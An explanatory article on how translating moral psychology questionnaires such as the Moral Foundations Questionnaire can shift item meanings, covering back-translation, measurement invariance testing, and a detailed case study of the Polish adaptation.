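# Translated moral psychology questionnaires and changes in the meaning of moral words

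## What do moral questionnaires ask, and how are they translated?

A moral psychology questionnaire is a list of short questions or statements, called items, that people rate on a numbered scale. Psychologists average the ratings and treat the average as a measure of how much weight a person gives to a moral concern, such as preventing suffering, treating people fairly or respecting authority. Most of the widely used questionnaires were first written in English, and researchers have since translated them into dozens of languages to compare moral values across countries.

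Moral words have connotations, or associations beyond their literal meaning, and a translation can lose some of these and add others. If the word a translator picks for "loyalty" sounds more military than the English one, or the word for "decency" more old-fashioned, people who hold the same values may rate the item differently in the two languages. Part of the gap between two countries' scores may then come from vocabulary. A shift in wording can also hide a real difference in values by making the scores equal. The same problem arises when artificial intelligence researchers give the translated questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treat the scores as measures of the models' values.

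### Moral Foundations Theory

The main questionnaire in this research comes from Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people are born prepared to develop several distinct moral concerns, and cultures develop them to different degrees. Its founders were reacting to an older view, in which Lawrence Kohlberg described moral development as a growing understanding of justice and Carol Gilligan added care for others as a separate strand. As Graham, Haidt and colleagues recount in *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Richard Shweder thought these were only the concerns that secular Western societies had elaborated most. Drawing on research in Bhubaneswar, India, he proposed that people around the world talk about morality in terms of three ethics. The ethic of autonomy protects individuals through ideas such as harm, rights and justice. The ethic of community preserves institutions and social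 order through duty, respect and loyalty. The ethic of divinity protects what is sacred in a person through purity, sanctity and sin.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who had worked with Shweder, wanted to connect this anthropology with evolutionary psychology. Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, compared five works, two on human universals, two on cultural differences and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the kinds of social situation that people or chimpanzees judge good or bad according to each work, and counted how many works mentioned each kind. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy came up in all five. They added purity because many religious and traditional rules concern food, sex, bathing and corpses, and they traced these rules to an evolved disgust at sources of disease. They argued that these four "modules" produce quick feelings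 of approval or disapproval, and that each culture builds its own virtues on them.

Haidt and Joseph's four modules did not yet include loyalty to one's group. They mentioned an "ingroup" module in a footnote as the best candidate for a fifth, and their table listed the word "loyalty" under hierarchy. In the 2013 chapter, loyalty is a separate foundation, alongside care, fairness, authority and purity. Graham and colleagues expected the list to change further. They also stressed that the theory describes what people moralize and does not judge what is right.

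In their 2004 essay, Haidt and Joseph argued that cultures can attach very different meanings to the same virtue. In their account, loyalty to friends draws on feelings about reciprocity, while loyalty to a chief or a general draws on feelings about hierarchy. Honor can mean integrity, chivalry, or the chastity of women. If they are right, speakers of a language with a good dictionary equivalent for "loyalty" may still think of a different concern when they read the word.

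### The original questionnaire

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) has 32 items based on moral foundations theory. A study validated it in 2011, and psychologists now call it the MFQ-1 to distinguish it from a later version. It has two parts, each using a six-point scale with no neutral midpoint. In the first, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second, they rate their agreement with statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

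The theory's authors changed the foundations' labels in 2012, and researchers still use both "purity" and "sanctity" for one of them. The table gives the other names and one item of each type.

| Foundation | Other names | Relevance item | Judgment item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | harm/care, care/harm | Whether or not someone suffered emotionally | Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue. |
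| Fairness | fairness/reciprocity, fairness/cheating | Whether or not someone acted unfairly | Justice is the most important requirement for a society. |
| Loyalty | ingroup/loyalty, loyalty/betrayal | Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty | I am proud of my country's history. |
| Authority | authority/respect, authority/subversion | Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn. |
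| Purity | purity/sanctity, sanctity/degradation | Whether or not someone violated standards of purity and decency | Chastity is an important and valuable virtue. |

The relevance items are abstract, and answering them requires some theorizing about one's own judgments. Haidt explains on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the team added the judgment items for this reason. In his experience, less educated respondents also find the relevance format harder to follow.

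Each foundation has six items, three of each type. Adding the six ratings gives a total from 0 to 30, and dividing by six gives an average on the original 0 to 5 scale. Most studies report the average. For comparison, Graham, Haidt and Nosek printed the totals of the average politically moderate American. As averages, these are about 3.4 for care, 3.4 for fairness, 2.7 for loyalty, 2.8 for authority and 2.1 for purity. Some researchers number the answers differently. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, for example, used 1 to 6, which raises every average by one point, so readers have to check the coding before comparing published scores.

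Because each foundation's score is a plain average of six items, a poor word choice that lowers the answers to one item by one point lowers the average by one sixth of a point, or about 0.17. A single word choice can also affect two items, since "unfairly" and "fairly" appear in two of the fairness items, "loyalty" and "loyal" in two of the loyalty items, and "respect for authority" in two of the authority items. If a translator's word for "loyalty" lowers the answers to both items by one point, the loyalty average falls by 0.33. For comparison, the gap between the loyalty and authority averages among moderate Americans is about 0.08.

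A 20-item short form has four items per foundation, so a one-point change in one item moves that foundation's average by 0.25. Haidt's team started from 40 items, and he writes on The Righteous Mind that 20 is the fewest they are willing to endorse.

The two remaining items are attention checks and do not count toward any score. One, in the relevance part, concerns whether someone was good at math, and the other is the statement that it is better to do good than to do bad. A respondent who rates mathematical skill as highly relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the items. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, a study with 2,212 participants, excluded 77 people for high ratings on the math item, which did not significantly change the results.

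The first respondents were volunteers who had found the website YourMorals.org on their own, out of curiosity about their morals, and answered the questionnaire in English. About 80% came from the United States, and the average respondent had a college degree. About 5% came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and Africa combined. The 2011 study compared Eastern with Western participants and found somewhat stronger concern for loyalty and purity among the Eastern ones. But Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* that these participants had also answered in English on a Western academic website, and were unlikely to represent their regions. The early research on the questionnaire therefore compared cultures without testing a translation.

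Three other questionnaires appear often in the same research. The MFQ-2, which Atari and colleagues developed with data from 25 populations, has 36 new items and splits fairness into equality and proportionality. They avoided the established term "equity" because in English it had recently shifted toward suggesting equal outcomes across groups. The Moral Foundations Vignettes use short scenes instead of abstract statements. Each scene shows someone violating one foundation, and respondents judge how wrong the behavior is. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which comes from a different tradition, measures agreement with implications of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Respondents rate nine items from 1 to 7. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether people ought to give a kidney to a stranger who needs one, and four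 concern instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb.

### From English into other languages

Most translators of questionnaires rely on back-translation, in which they translate the translated text back into the source language and compare the result with the original. The psychologist Richard Brislin set out the method in 1970. According to Tyupa's *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Translation as a Quality Assessment Tool* (2011), it has since spread to marketing, educational testing and nursing research.

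The translation of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale shows the full routine. Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, describe how the Psychological Science Accelerator, an international network of laboratories, went about it. One set of translators produced a first version from the English. A second set, working independently, translated that version back. Both sets then met with a language coordinator, looked for discrepancies between the texts and agreed on a corrected version. Two fluent speakers from outside academia read this version and explained how they understood it, and the translators discussed any misunderstandings. Finally the laboratories that were to collect the data proposed adjustments for their local participants. (For Turkish the network skipped all this and reused an earlier translation.)

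Some other projects use larger pretests, and some add a panel of expert judges. The International Test Commission, which publishes standards for psychological testing, began work on common guidelines in 1994. *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017), the current edition, has 18 guidelines in six groups. Five cover the development of the translated test, and four cover what the Commission calls confirmation, which means collecting answers from real respondents and checking statistically that the two versions work alike. Under these guidelines a careful translation is only part of the work, but many projects stop once the back-translation looks right.

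Back-translation is popular because a research team that reads no Turkish or Thai can still compare the original English with the version translated back into English. But the team never examines the text its respondents will read, and the translation back into English can undo a shift in meaning made in the first translation, which hides the shift from the team.

One loyalty item reads, "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself." Suppose a German translator finds no natural equivalent for "team player" and writes *sich in die Gruppe einfügen*, roughly "to fit into the group." The German phrase suggests giving way, which the English idiom does not. "Team player" is praise in an English job reference, whereas a parent might tell a difficult child to fit in. A second translator then puts the German sentence into English. If she knows the questionnaire, or looks for the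 usual English idiom that contrasts with self-expression, she writes "team player." The committee sees an exact match and approves the item. German respondents then rate a sentence about conformity, and some who admire team players will disagree with it.

Project leaders know about part of this risk. The translation instructions for Futures Consciousness, a psychological scale from the University of Turku in Finland, call for a back-translator who has not seen the test before. That rule is harder to enforce for the MFQ-1, whose English text has been online since 2008. Even a skilled translator who has never seen the original can produce similar wording, because the original is in natural English and the translator aims for natural English too.

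Back-translation also flags problems where there are none. If "defenseless animal" comes back as "helpless animal," the committee may spend time on a difference that exists only in English. Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared the problems the method flagged with those native speakers found when they checked the translation itself. Back-translation uncovered some problems, but it produced quite a number of false alarms and missed many other problems. Dept notes in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that Brislin himself had described shortcomings of the method. Dept co-founded a translation company and has a commercial interest in more elaborate procedures, though Behr's results also show that back-translation is unreliable.

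Having a bilingual expert compare the two versions side by side avoids back-translation, but it may not be enough either. Oshiro and colleagues asked one experienced reviewer per language to mark any item of the Oxford scale with a problematic translation. The reviewers marked six cases across 14 translations of nine items. All six were in Hungarian or Spanish and concerned grammar. Yet when the team analyzed thousands of respondents' answers, none of the 14 translations passed the statistical test that would justify comparing its average scores directly with the English ones. Oshiro and colleagues could not tell from their data whether the reviewers had missed shifts in connotation, or the translations were fine and the respondents' cultures differed in how they relate the ideas to one another.

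Finished translations are easy to get. The theory's website offers versions of the MFQ-1 in many languages, and Psychometriglossia, a site at the University of Oregon, shares dozens of psychological measures in 31 languages that anyone may download, edit and use. The files do not always include information about how the translations were made. For example, the makers of the Polish MFQ-1 stated that it was not a faithful translation, but *Amending the Polish Adaptation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire* notes that few people outside Poland would know this.

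Translated questionnaires are convenient for people who test language models. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot expresses different values in Arabic and English can use them instead of writing moral questions in both languages, and psychologists have already collected human scores for many of them. The items are short and each answer is a single digit, so a program can give a model the whole questionnaire hundreds of times in each language, average the answers as psychologists do, and compare the result with the average for human respondents in Egypt or the United States.

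## What must hold before scores in two languages can be compared?

Comparing an average score from Egypt with one from the United States makes sense only if the items work the same way in Arabic and English. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It means that a person with a given level of concern for purity, for example, would give the same answers in either language, apart from chance. The two countries' averages may still differ. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, cite a 2014 review in which very few comparative studies had checked for invariance before comparing groups, but they add that the check has since become more common. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2025) found that psychology researchers rarely ran the tests and reported them poorly, and that violations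 were frequent.

### A model of how people answer

Nobody can observe a person's concern for purity directly. The tests therefore treat it as a latent variable, an unobserved trait that influences the answers to all the purity items. For person i in group g, the score on item j is:

score(i, j, g) = intercept(j, g) + loading(j, g) × trait(i, g) + error(i, j, g)

Statisticians usually write this as y = ν + λη + ε, with the same indices. The terms mean the following:

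- The trait (η) is the person's level of concern for purity. Its zero point is usually the average of one of the groups, and its unit is usually that group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ.
- The intercept (ν) is the score the item is expected to get from someone whose trait is at zero.
- The loading (λ) is the number of points by which the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit.
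- The error (ε) covers everything else that affects this answer, such as a personal experience with the topic or a slip of the finger. It averages out to zero.

If the purity item "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" has an intercept of 2.0 and a loading of 0.7, a person one unit above zero on the trait has an expected score of 2.7. If she marks 3, the error is 0.3.

A translation can change an item's intercept or its loading. If the translator's word for "chastity" sounds quaint, people may agree less with the item regardless of how much they care about purity, which lowers the intercept. If the word is so rare that some respondents guess at its meaning, their answers depend less on how much they care about purity, which lowers the loading.

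### What each level of invariance permits

Researchers distinguish four levels of invariance, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages as well |
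| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | The same as with scalar invariance |

Configural invariance fails if, for example, answers to the purity items form one cluster in one country but two in another, one about sex and one about disgust. A single purity score would then properly describe only the first country. Even when the structure is the same everywhere, Leitgöb and colleagues say this is not enough to compare scores, because answers may still depend more strongly on the trait in one language than in the other.

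Under metric invariance, a one-unit difference in the trait changes the score on each item by the same number of points in every group. Researchers can then ask whether concern for purity rises more steeply with age in one country than in another. Leitgöb and colleagues allow comparisons only of covariances and regression slopes at this level, while *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* also allows comparisons of correlations between latent variables. Averages still can't be compared, because people with the same level of the trait may score higher on an item in one language than in another. Comparing two countries' purity averages requires scalar invariance, which rules out such differences.

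Most applied studies skip the strict level because unequal error variances do not bias group averages, though they do affect comparisons between individuals. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even under strict invariance, two people from different groups who have the same total score can have different expected levels of the trait. Every score contains some error, so the best estimate of a person's trait lies between the person's score and their group's average. If the group averages differ, so do the estimates. Sočan illustrates this with a resilience questionnaire on which people with more education averaged about a third of a standard deviation higher. By his formula, if one person from each group scores at the less educated group's average, the more educated person's expected resilience is about 0.07 standard deviations higher. This gap is small, and it shrinks as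 a questionnaire becomes more reliable.

### An illustration with six purity items

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an English-speaking group and a second group, which answers a translation, care equally about purity, so both have a trait average of zero. In English, each of the six purity items has an intercept of 2.0, so the English-speaking group's scale average is 2.0. The translation makes two of the items easier to agree with, which raises their intercepts to 2.6. The second group's scale average is then (4 × 2.0 + 2 × 2.6) / 6 = 2.2.

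The second group now appears to care more about purity, by 0.2 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, that is a quarter of a standard deviation. With 400 respondents in each group, an ordinary significance test would clearly detect this false difference, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain. The same error would hide a real difference of 0.2 points in the other direction.

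A changed loading distorts different statistics than a changed intercept does. Suppose the intercepts are equal, but the translation makes two of the six items so obscure that their loadings fall from 0.7 to 0.1. The average loading then falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Suppose also that in both groups the trait has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with religiosity, and that each item has an error variance of 0.9. The table shows what a researcher would find.

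| | English | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Average loading | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the scale score | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Rise in the scale score per standard deviation of religiosity | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Correlation of the scale score with religiosity | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Error in the scores pulls both correlations below 0.6, but it lowers the one from the translated questionnaire more. The researcher might conclude that religion has less to do with purity in the second country, when the only difference is two badly worded items.

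The scale averages are equal in this second example only because both groups have a trait average of zero. If both trait averages were one unit higher, the weaker loadings would put the second group's scale average 0.2 points below the first group's.

In *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups*, Steinmetz (2013) simulated how one or two unequal intercepts or loadings affect ordinary scale averages. Unequal intercepts substantially changed the difference between the groups' averages and the chance of finding a significant one, but unequal loadings had only small effects on the averages. So when countries are ranked by their purity scores, a word that makes an item easier or harder to agree with is usually a more serious problem than one that changes how strongly the item is related to purity.

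### How researchers test for invariance

If the second group in the first example really cared more about purity, its scores should have been higher on all six items, in proportion to their loadings, but they were higher on only two. Invariance tests check for this kind of mismatch between items that are supposed to measure the same trait.

The usual method is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog introduced in 1971. The researcher specifies which items measure which trait. Software then estimates the intercepts, loadings and error variances that best reproduce the items' averages and the relationships between items in each group. At first each group gets its own values. The researcher then repeats the analysis with the same loadings for every group, and then with the same intercepts as well. No restriction can improve the model's fit to the data, but if one worsens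 it a great deal, the researcher rejects that level of invariance.

Three numbers commonly describe how well a model fits:

- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than a baseline in which the items are unrelated. Its best value is 1.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while taking the complexity of the model into account. Lower is better.
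- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. Lower is better here too.

In 1999 Hu and Bentler recommended a CFI above .95, an RMSEA below .06 and an SRMR below .08, and many researchers still use these cutoffs. Chen proposed in 2007 that from one level of invariance to the next, the CFI should fall by no more than .01 and the RMSEA should rise by no more than .015. The chi-square test, an older alternative, shows whether the loss of fit is statistically significant, but in large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences.

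The choice of criterion can change the verdict. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, examined questions about trust in other people and in political institutions, using answers from more than half a million respondents to the European Social Survey in 39 countries. The basic model fitted very well, with a CFI of at least .99 in every round of the survey. The chi-square test nevertheless rejected both metric and scalar invariance across countries. Chen's cutoffs gave some support to metric invariance, but none to scalar invariance. (Bratt himself favors a less strict use of these tests, and researchers disagree about this.)

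Sometimes the analysis breaks down before anyone can judge the fit. The program improves its estimates step by step, and if they never settle on stable values, the model has failed to converge. In other cases the estimates settle on impossible values, such as a correlation above 1 between two traits. Statisticians then call the matrix of relationships between the traits "not positive definite". This often means that the model has more traits than can be distinguished in the data. If respondents answer the loyalty and authority items in nearly the same way, the program has no basis for separating the two. Small samples can cause the same problems, so a breakdown does not prove that the theory behind the questionnaire is wrong. Researchers have run into both problems with the MFQ-1.

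### Finding the items responsible

A rejected model shows that something differs between the groups, but not which items are responsible. In educational testing, psychologists look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people with the same level of the trait answer an item differently depending on their group. One way to detect it is to account for the groups' estimated difference on the trait and then check whether group membership still predicts answers to the item. The differential functioning is uniform if the gap between the groups' answers is the same at every level of the trait, which corresponds to a changed intercept. It is nonuniform if the gap grows or shrinks with the trait, which corresponds to a changed loading.

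Once researchers know which items work differently across groups, they can let those items have different parameters in each group and use the others to compare the groups, an approach called partial invariance. Some methodologists consider two items per trait enough if they work the same way in each group; some simulations support this view and others contradict it. In the purity example, the four unaffected items would show that the groups do not differ on the trait. But the correction applies only to the trait average that the statistical model estimates. The plain average of the six items, which most studies using the MFQ-1 report, would still be 0.2 points too high. For this reason Steinmetz considers plain averages comparable only under full invariance.

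Checking items one by one becomes impractical with many countries, since 50 countries form 1,225 pairs for every item. In *IRT studies of many groups* (2014), Muthén and Asparouhov describe their alignment method, which handles all the groups at once. It starts from a model in which every group has its own intercepts and loadings. The program then looks for the trait averages and variances that make as many of these parameters as possible match across groups. It allows a few large mismatches to avoid many medium-sized ones.

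In the purity example, the program could set the two trait averages equal, which leaves four items matching exactly and two off by 0.6 points. Or it could attribute the 0.2-point gap to the trait, but then two items would be off by 0.4 points and the other four by 0.2. Alignment selects the first solution, which is correct here.

If the translation had raised four of the six items by 0.6 points, however, the largest set of matching items would be the four faulty ones. The alignment program would wrongly report that the second group cares more about purity and would flag the two well-translated items as the problem. Muthén and Asparouhov warn of this, and as a rough rule they trust the results when no more than 25% of the parameters differ between groups. Above that, they recommend a simulation to check whether the method can recover the right averages. The share was 22% in their own analysis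 of a civic knowledge test that students in 14 countries took in 1999 and 2009.

Leitgöb and colleagues give a stricter rule of thumb of 20%, but they add that the percentage doesn't really determine whether alignment works. Alignment has worked when half of the parameters differed. It fails when a pattern simpler than the true one also fits the data, as with the four faulty purity items.

### Wording, culture and response style

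If a researcher has found the two purity items with raised intercepts, the translation is an obvious possible cause, but there are at least two others.

An item may work differently in two languages because the translator chose a milder word than the English one. Even when the translation is perfect, the item's content can relate to the trait differently in two cultures. The loyalty item "I am proud of my country's history" is easy to translate into German, but a German who cares a great deal about loyalty may still hesitate to agree with it because of the Nazi period.

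Countries can also differ in response style, which is how people use a rating scale regardless of an item's content. In some places, people may be more reluctant to disagree with a statement or more likely to choose the ends of the scale. Heine, Lehman and colleagues describe a related problem, in which people rate themselves by comparison with others in their own culture. Someone of average piety in a very devout country and someone of average piety in a secular one may both give themselves middling scores, even though the first is much more devout.

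The two purity intercepts could be 0.6 points higher because the translator softened two words, because local religious teaching puts special weight on those two topics, or because both items ask for agreement with a statement and people in that country tend to agree. All three causes can produce the same ratings, and the program receives only the ratings. In most studies, everyone who reads the Turkish version lives in Turkey and everyone who reads the English version lives somewhere else, so comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the country.

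A response style that affects every item equally is even harder to detect, because the test may not fail at all. If people in one country rate all six purity items half a point higher, the items still match one another, and the shift looks like a difference in the trait. Something similar happened in the European Social Survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, when nine of 31 countries let respondents fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Reported trust in those countries dropped sharply in that round and recovered afterward, and Bratt attributes this to the change of method. Alignment did not detect the problem. Among the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, the share of differing parameters for political trust was 18% in the affected round, compared with 27% in the round before and 23% in the round after.

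To find out why an item behaves differently, researchers need evidence beyond the ratings, and one way to get it is to ask the respondents. In a 2017 study described by Leitgöb and colleagues, Meitinger tested questions about national pride in Germany, Great Britain, Mexico, Spain and the United States and found metric but not scalar invariance. She also asked respondents in an online survey to explain their answers. Many Mexicans took a question about pride in their country's social security system to be about safety from crime, and one wrote that there was a lot of violence. Spaniards, who share a language with them, thought of health benefits. Americans and Britons also differed, with Americans mostly thinking of retirement benefits and Britons of many kinds of benefit.

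## How can a translation change what an item asks?

Translators sometimes change an item on purpose, because a close translation would confuse people or refer to something foreign to their lives. Psychologists call this adaptation. It can make a questionnaire work better in one country but make its scores harder to compare with those from elsewhere. The Polish version of the MFQ-1 shows both effects.

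Tomasz Jarmakowski-Kostrzanowski and Lilianna Jarmakowska-Kostrzanowska published that version in 2016. They had tested an experimental translation on 224 people and then modified ten of the 30 scored items. By their account, four of the ten were too ambiguous for respondents, four correlated with other items in ways that contradicted the theory, and two had loadings that were too low. They also wanted wording that was easier for Poles to understand and that suited Polish society. The theory's website offers this version without warning that it departs from the English.

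In *Amending the Polish Adaptation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-PL)*, Kelley, Fanslau and Kałowski (2023) compared the Polish text with the English, found ten items that differed in meaning and retranslated them. They could not tell why each item differed, because the 2016 article does not make clear which items its authors modified and why.

By then researchers were already using the adapted version in cross-country studies. *The effects of culture and moral foundations on moral judgments* (2021) tested whether concern for authority explains the link between a culture's acceptance of unequal power and people's judgments of lies told to a supervisor. The paper used the translations on the theory's website and, as Kelley and colleagues point out, did not mention that the Polish one was different. Four of the six authority items are among the ten. *Future of nature, our future*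 (Nowakowska and Rönnlund, 2023) used the adapted version and a Swedish version to survey 150 Poles and 151 Swedes about environmental behavior.

Someone who reads only the English report of a study that used a translated questionnaire has little chance of noticing that an item's meaning has changed. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* (Paruzel-Czachura, Domurat and Nowak, 2023) reports on 479 Polish women who were given the adapted questionnaire. It quotes the sample item for care as "It can never be right to kill a human being," but the Polish sentence the women read did not include the word "never."

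### The ten altered items

The table gives the 2016 wording, translated into English. Some items changed in more than one way, and the last column shows the main change.

| Foundation | English item | 2016 Polish version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | It can never be right to kill a human being. | Killing another person is, in the vast majority of cases, morally wrong. | Strength |
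| Authority | Whether or not an action caused chaos or disorder | Whether someone's actions destroy the established order of social life | Strength |
| Loyalty | Whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty | Whether someone showed a lack of loyalty to their group | Scope |
| Authority | Whether or not someone conformed to the traditions of society | Whether someone followed tradition | Scope |
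| Authority | Respect for authority is something all children need to learn. | All children should learn respect for power and authority. | Scope |
| Fairness | Whether or not some people were treated differently than others | Whether anyone was treated differently than others | Scope |
| Loyalty | It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself. | Solidarity with one's group matters more than being faithful to one's own views. | Historical association |
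| Authority | Men and women each have different roles to play in society. | The roles of women and men in society are, and should be, different. | Added claim |
| Fairness | It is morally wrong that rich children inherit a lot of money and poor children nothing. | It is morally wrong that rich people's children have a much better start in life than poor people's. | Object |
| Fairness | Justice is the most important requirement for a society. | Treating citizens justly is the basis of a good society. | Object |

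A person who accepts killing in self-defense should disagree that it can never be right to kill, but can fully agree with the Polish wording, that killing is wrong in the vast majority of cases. Kelley and colleagues expect such people to score higher on the Polish item. Some absolute pacifists may score lower on it because they reject the exceptions it allows. They could even score below people who accept killing in self-defense, and so appear to care less about harm. This matters in a study of abortion, where some respondents oppose all killing on principle and may object to "the vast majority."

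Adding "to their group" narrows the loyalty item, which in English also covers disloyalty to a friend or spouse. Kelley and colleagues expect the narrower item to get higher ratings, because the theory holds that people evolved to favor their own groups. But someone who values loyalty to friends and distrusts group loyalty would rate the Polish item lower. Removing "of society" broadens the tradition item, so respondents may now think of family customs or the Church.

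The Polish word for solidarity, *solidarność*, is also the name of the trade union that led the opposition to communist rule in the 1980s, so Kelley and colleagues suspect that Poles of different ages will respond to it differently. For someone who went on strike in 1980, standing with the group and being faithful to one's views may have been the same thing, in which case it would be odd to ask them to choose between the two. The translation also narrowed the second half of the sentence from expressing oneself, which people can do through clothes or behavior, to being faithful to one's views.

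The Polish item on men and women includes "and should be," so it contains two claims. Someone who believes that the sexes do have different roles, and regrets it, can agree with the English item but has to reject half of the Polish one.

The inheritance item now concerns a different issue, since a person can defend parents' right to leave money to their children and still think it wrong that poor children go to worse schools. Brzozowska and Prusak (2025), in *Intuicje moralne osób o różnych poglądach ekonomicznych*, found that Poles with right-wing economic views scored lower on fairness than those with left-wing views. They suggest that the fairness scale measures support for equality more than support for rewarding people by merit, and they quote two items as evidence, both of which are among the ten altered ones. The English originals also concern equality, so their explanation probably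 holds for the MFQ-1 in general, but the size of the difference they found may depend on the Polish wording.

A translation that makes an item's wording stronger or weaker mainly shifts the item's intercept in the statistical model. A translation that adds a claim or introduces a new object can also change which people agree, and so raise or lower the item's loading. A historical association can make an item work differently for two generations within Poland, even in a study that includes no other country.

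### What the revision left in place

Kałowski, who had not worked on the new wording, translated the whole revised questionnaire back into English. A Polish teacher, a psycholinguist and a psychologist then independently reviewed the result and found it equivalent to the original in meaning and tone. However, the two English texts differ in several places.

One purity item asks whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. In the back-translation from Polish, the person acted "in such a way as to not offend God." Avoiding offense is easier than earning approval, since a person who never helps anyone might manage it. The Polish sentence also implies that the person had God in mind, whereas an atheist can act in a way that God would approve of without intending to. The sentence dates from 2016 and was not among the ten that Kelley and colleagues replaced. Another item, on the making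 of laws, mentions the government in English but not in Polish.

Some discrepancies were harmless. In the same item on laws, "fairly" became "equally" in the back-translation, but the Polish word *sprawiedliwie* means "justly" or "fairly," so the shift occurred in the translation back into English.

The word "authority" was harder to translate. Polish has *władza*, which means power or the people who hold it, and *autorytet*, which usually means a person others look up to. The 2016 item about children used both words. Kelley and colleagues objected that this added "power" to the English meaning, and kept only *autorytet*. But they left only *władza* in another item, about showing a lack of respect for authority. In the revised questionnaire, "respect for authority" therefore concerns admired people in the item about children and people in power in the other. In the Polish edition of their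 article, *Korekta językowa polskiej adaptacji Kwestionariusza kodów moralnych (MFQ-PL)*, they equate the English word with *władza* in one sentence and with *autorytet* two sentences later. Perhaps the 2016 item used both words because neither is enough alone.

The answer options for the relevance items, which make up half the questionnaire, also differ. The third of the six options, scored as 2, means "slightly relevant" in English but "rather unimportant" on both Polish scales. An American who finds a consideration slightly relevant marks 2, while a Pole with the same opinion has to choose "rather important," which counts as 3. Kelley and colleagues restored the longer descriptions of the two end points that the 2016 version had left out, but kept the Polish labels in between. If this difference raised one in three relevance answers by a point, every foundation's average would rise by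 about 0.17.

### What the respondents' answers show

Kelley and colleagues gave their revision to 531 Polish residents. They restored the two attention checks that the 2016 version had omitted and excluded 59 people for their answers to them, which left 472 respondents with an average age of 22. Of the 59 excluded, 54 had rated skill at math as at least "rather important" to judging right and wrong.

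The next table compares their results with those published for the 2016 version. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which rises toward 1 as the items of a scale correlate more strongly with one another.

| Foundation | Items retranslated | Reliability, 2016 version | Reliability, revision | Mean, 2016 version | Mean, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | .67 | .57 | 4.05 | 3.76 |
| Fairness | 3 | .62 | .62 | 3.88 | 3.58 |
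| Loyalty | 2 | .71 | .69 | 2.85 | 2.77 |
| Authority | 4 | .70 | .73 | 2.57 | 2.39 |
| Purity | 0 | .83 | .77 | 2.95 | 2.35 |

The 2016 version is more reliable for care and purity. Its alpha for care is .67, compared with .57 for the new version. For six items, these correspond to average correlations between items of about .25 and .18. The new wording cannot explain the drop for purity, because Kelley and colleagues retranslated none of the purity items. Their sample is a likelier cause, because it was about 11 years younger on average than the earlier one and had a somewhat smaller share of women. *Moral Intuitions and Pathological Personality Traits in Young Adults Sample* (Kabziński and Śliwerski, 2025) reports a reliability of .78 for purity and .63 for care among 272 people with an average age of 25 who took the 2016 version. Among people of similar age, then, the 2016 version has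 almost no advantage on purity, and its advantage on care shrinks from .10 to .06.

The 2016 version also did better in confirmatory factor analysis. The revision's fit to the five-foundation model was at first unacceptable. Kelley and colleagues then let the errors of seven pairs of items correlate, which allows two items to resemble each other for reasons other than their shared foundation. Even so, the CFI reached only .77, far below the usual cutoff of .95, and the RMSEA was .073. The 2016 version had a lower RMSEA of .062, and its degrees of freedom imply that its model had no correlated errors. No CFI was reported for that version.

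Neither version separates the five foundations cleanly. In the model for the revised version, the estimated correlations among loyalty, authority and purity, and between care and fairness, range from .88 to 1.00, while correlations between the two groups are close to zero. Respondents answered almost as if the questionnaire measured two concerns. Closer translation did not fix this, and Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the problem may lie in the English items themselves.

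Every foundation scored lower on the revision, but these lower means are not clear evidence that the new wording changed people's answers. Purity shows the largest gap, 0.60 points, even though its six Polish sentences are the same in both versions. People in their early twenties may care less about chastity and God than people in their thirties, and the restored end-point descriptions may have affected some answers. If such differences can change the purity score by 0.60 points, they can also account for the gaps of 0.08 to 0.30 in the other foundations. The killing item could explain the care gap alone only if its average differed by 1.7 points between the two versions.

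Which version has the higher means depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. The answers run from 1 to 6 in the 2016 questionnaire, as Kelley and colleagues reprint it, and from 0 to 5 in the revision. If the 2016 means are on the 1 to 6 scale, one point has to be subtracted from each to compare them with the revision's. The 2016 means are then all lower, by 0.40 for purity and by 0.70 to 0.92 for the others, so purity has the smallest gap instead of the largest.

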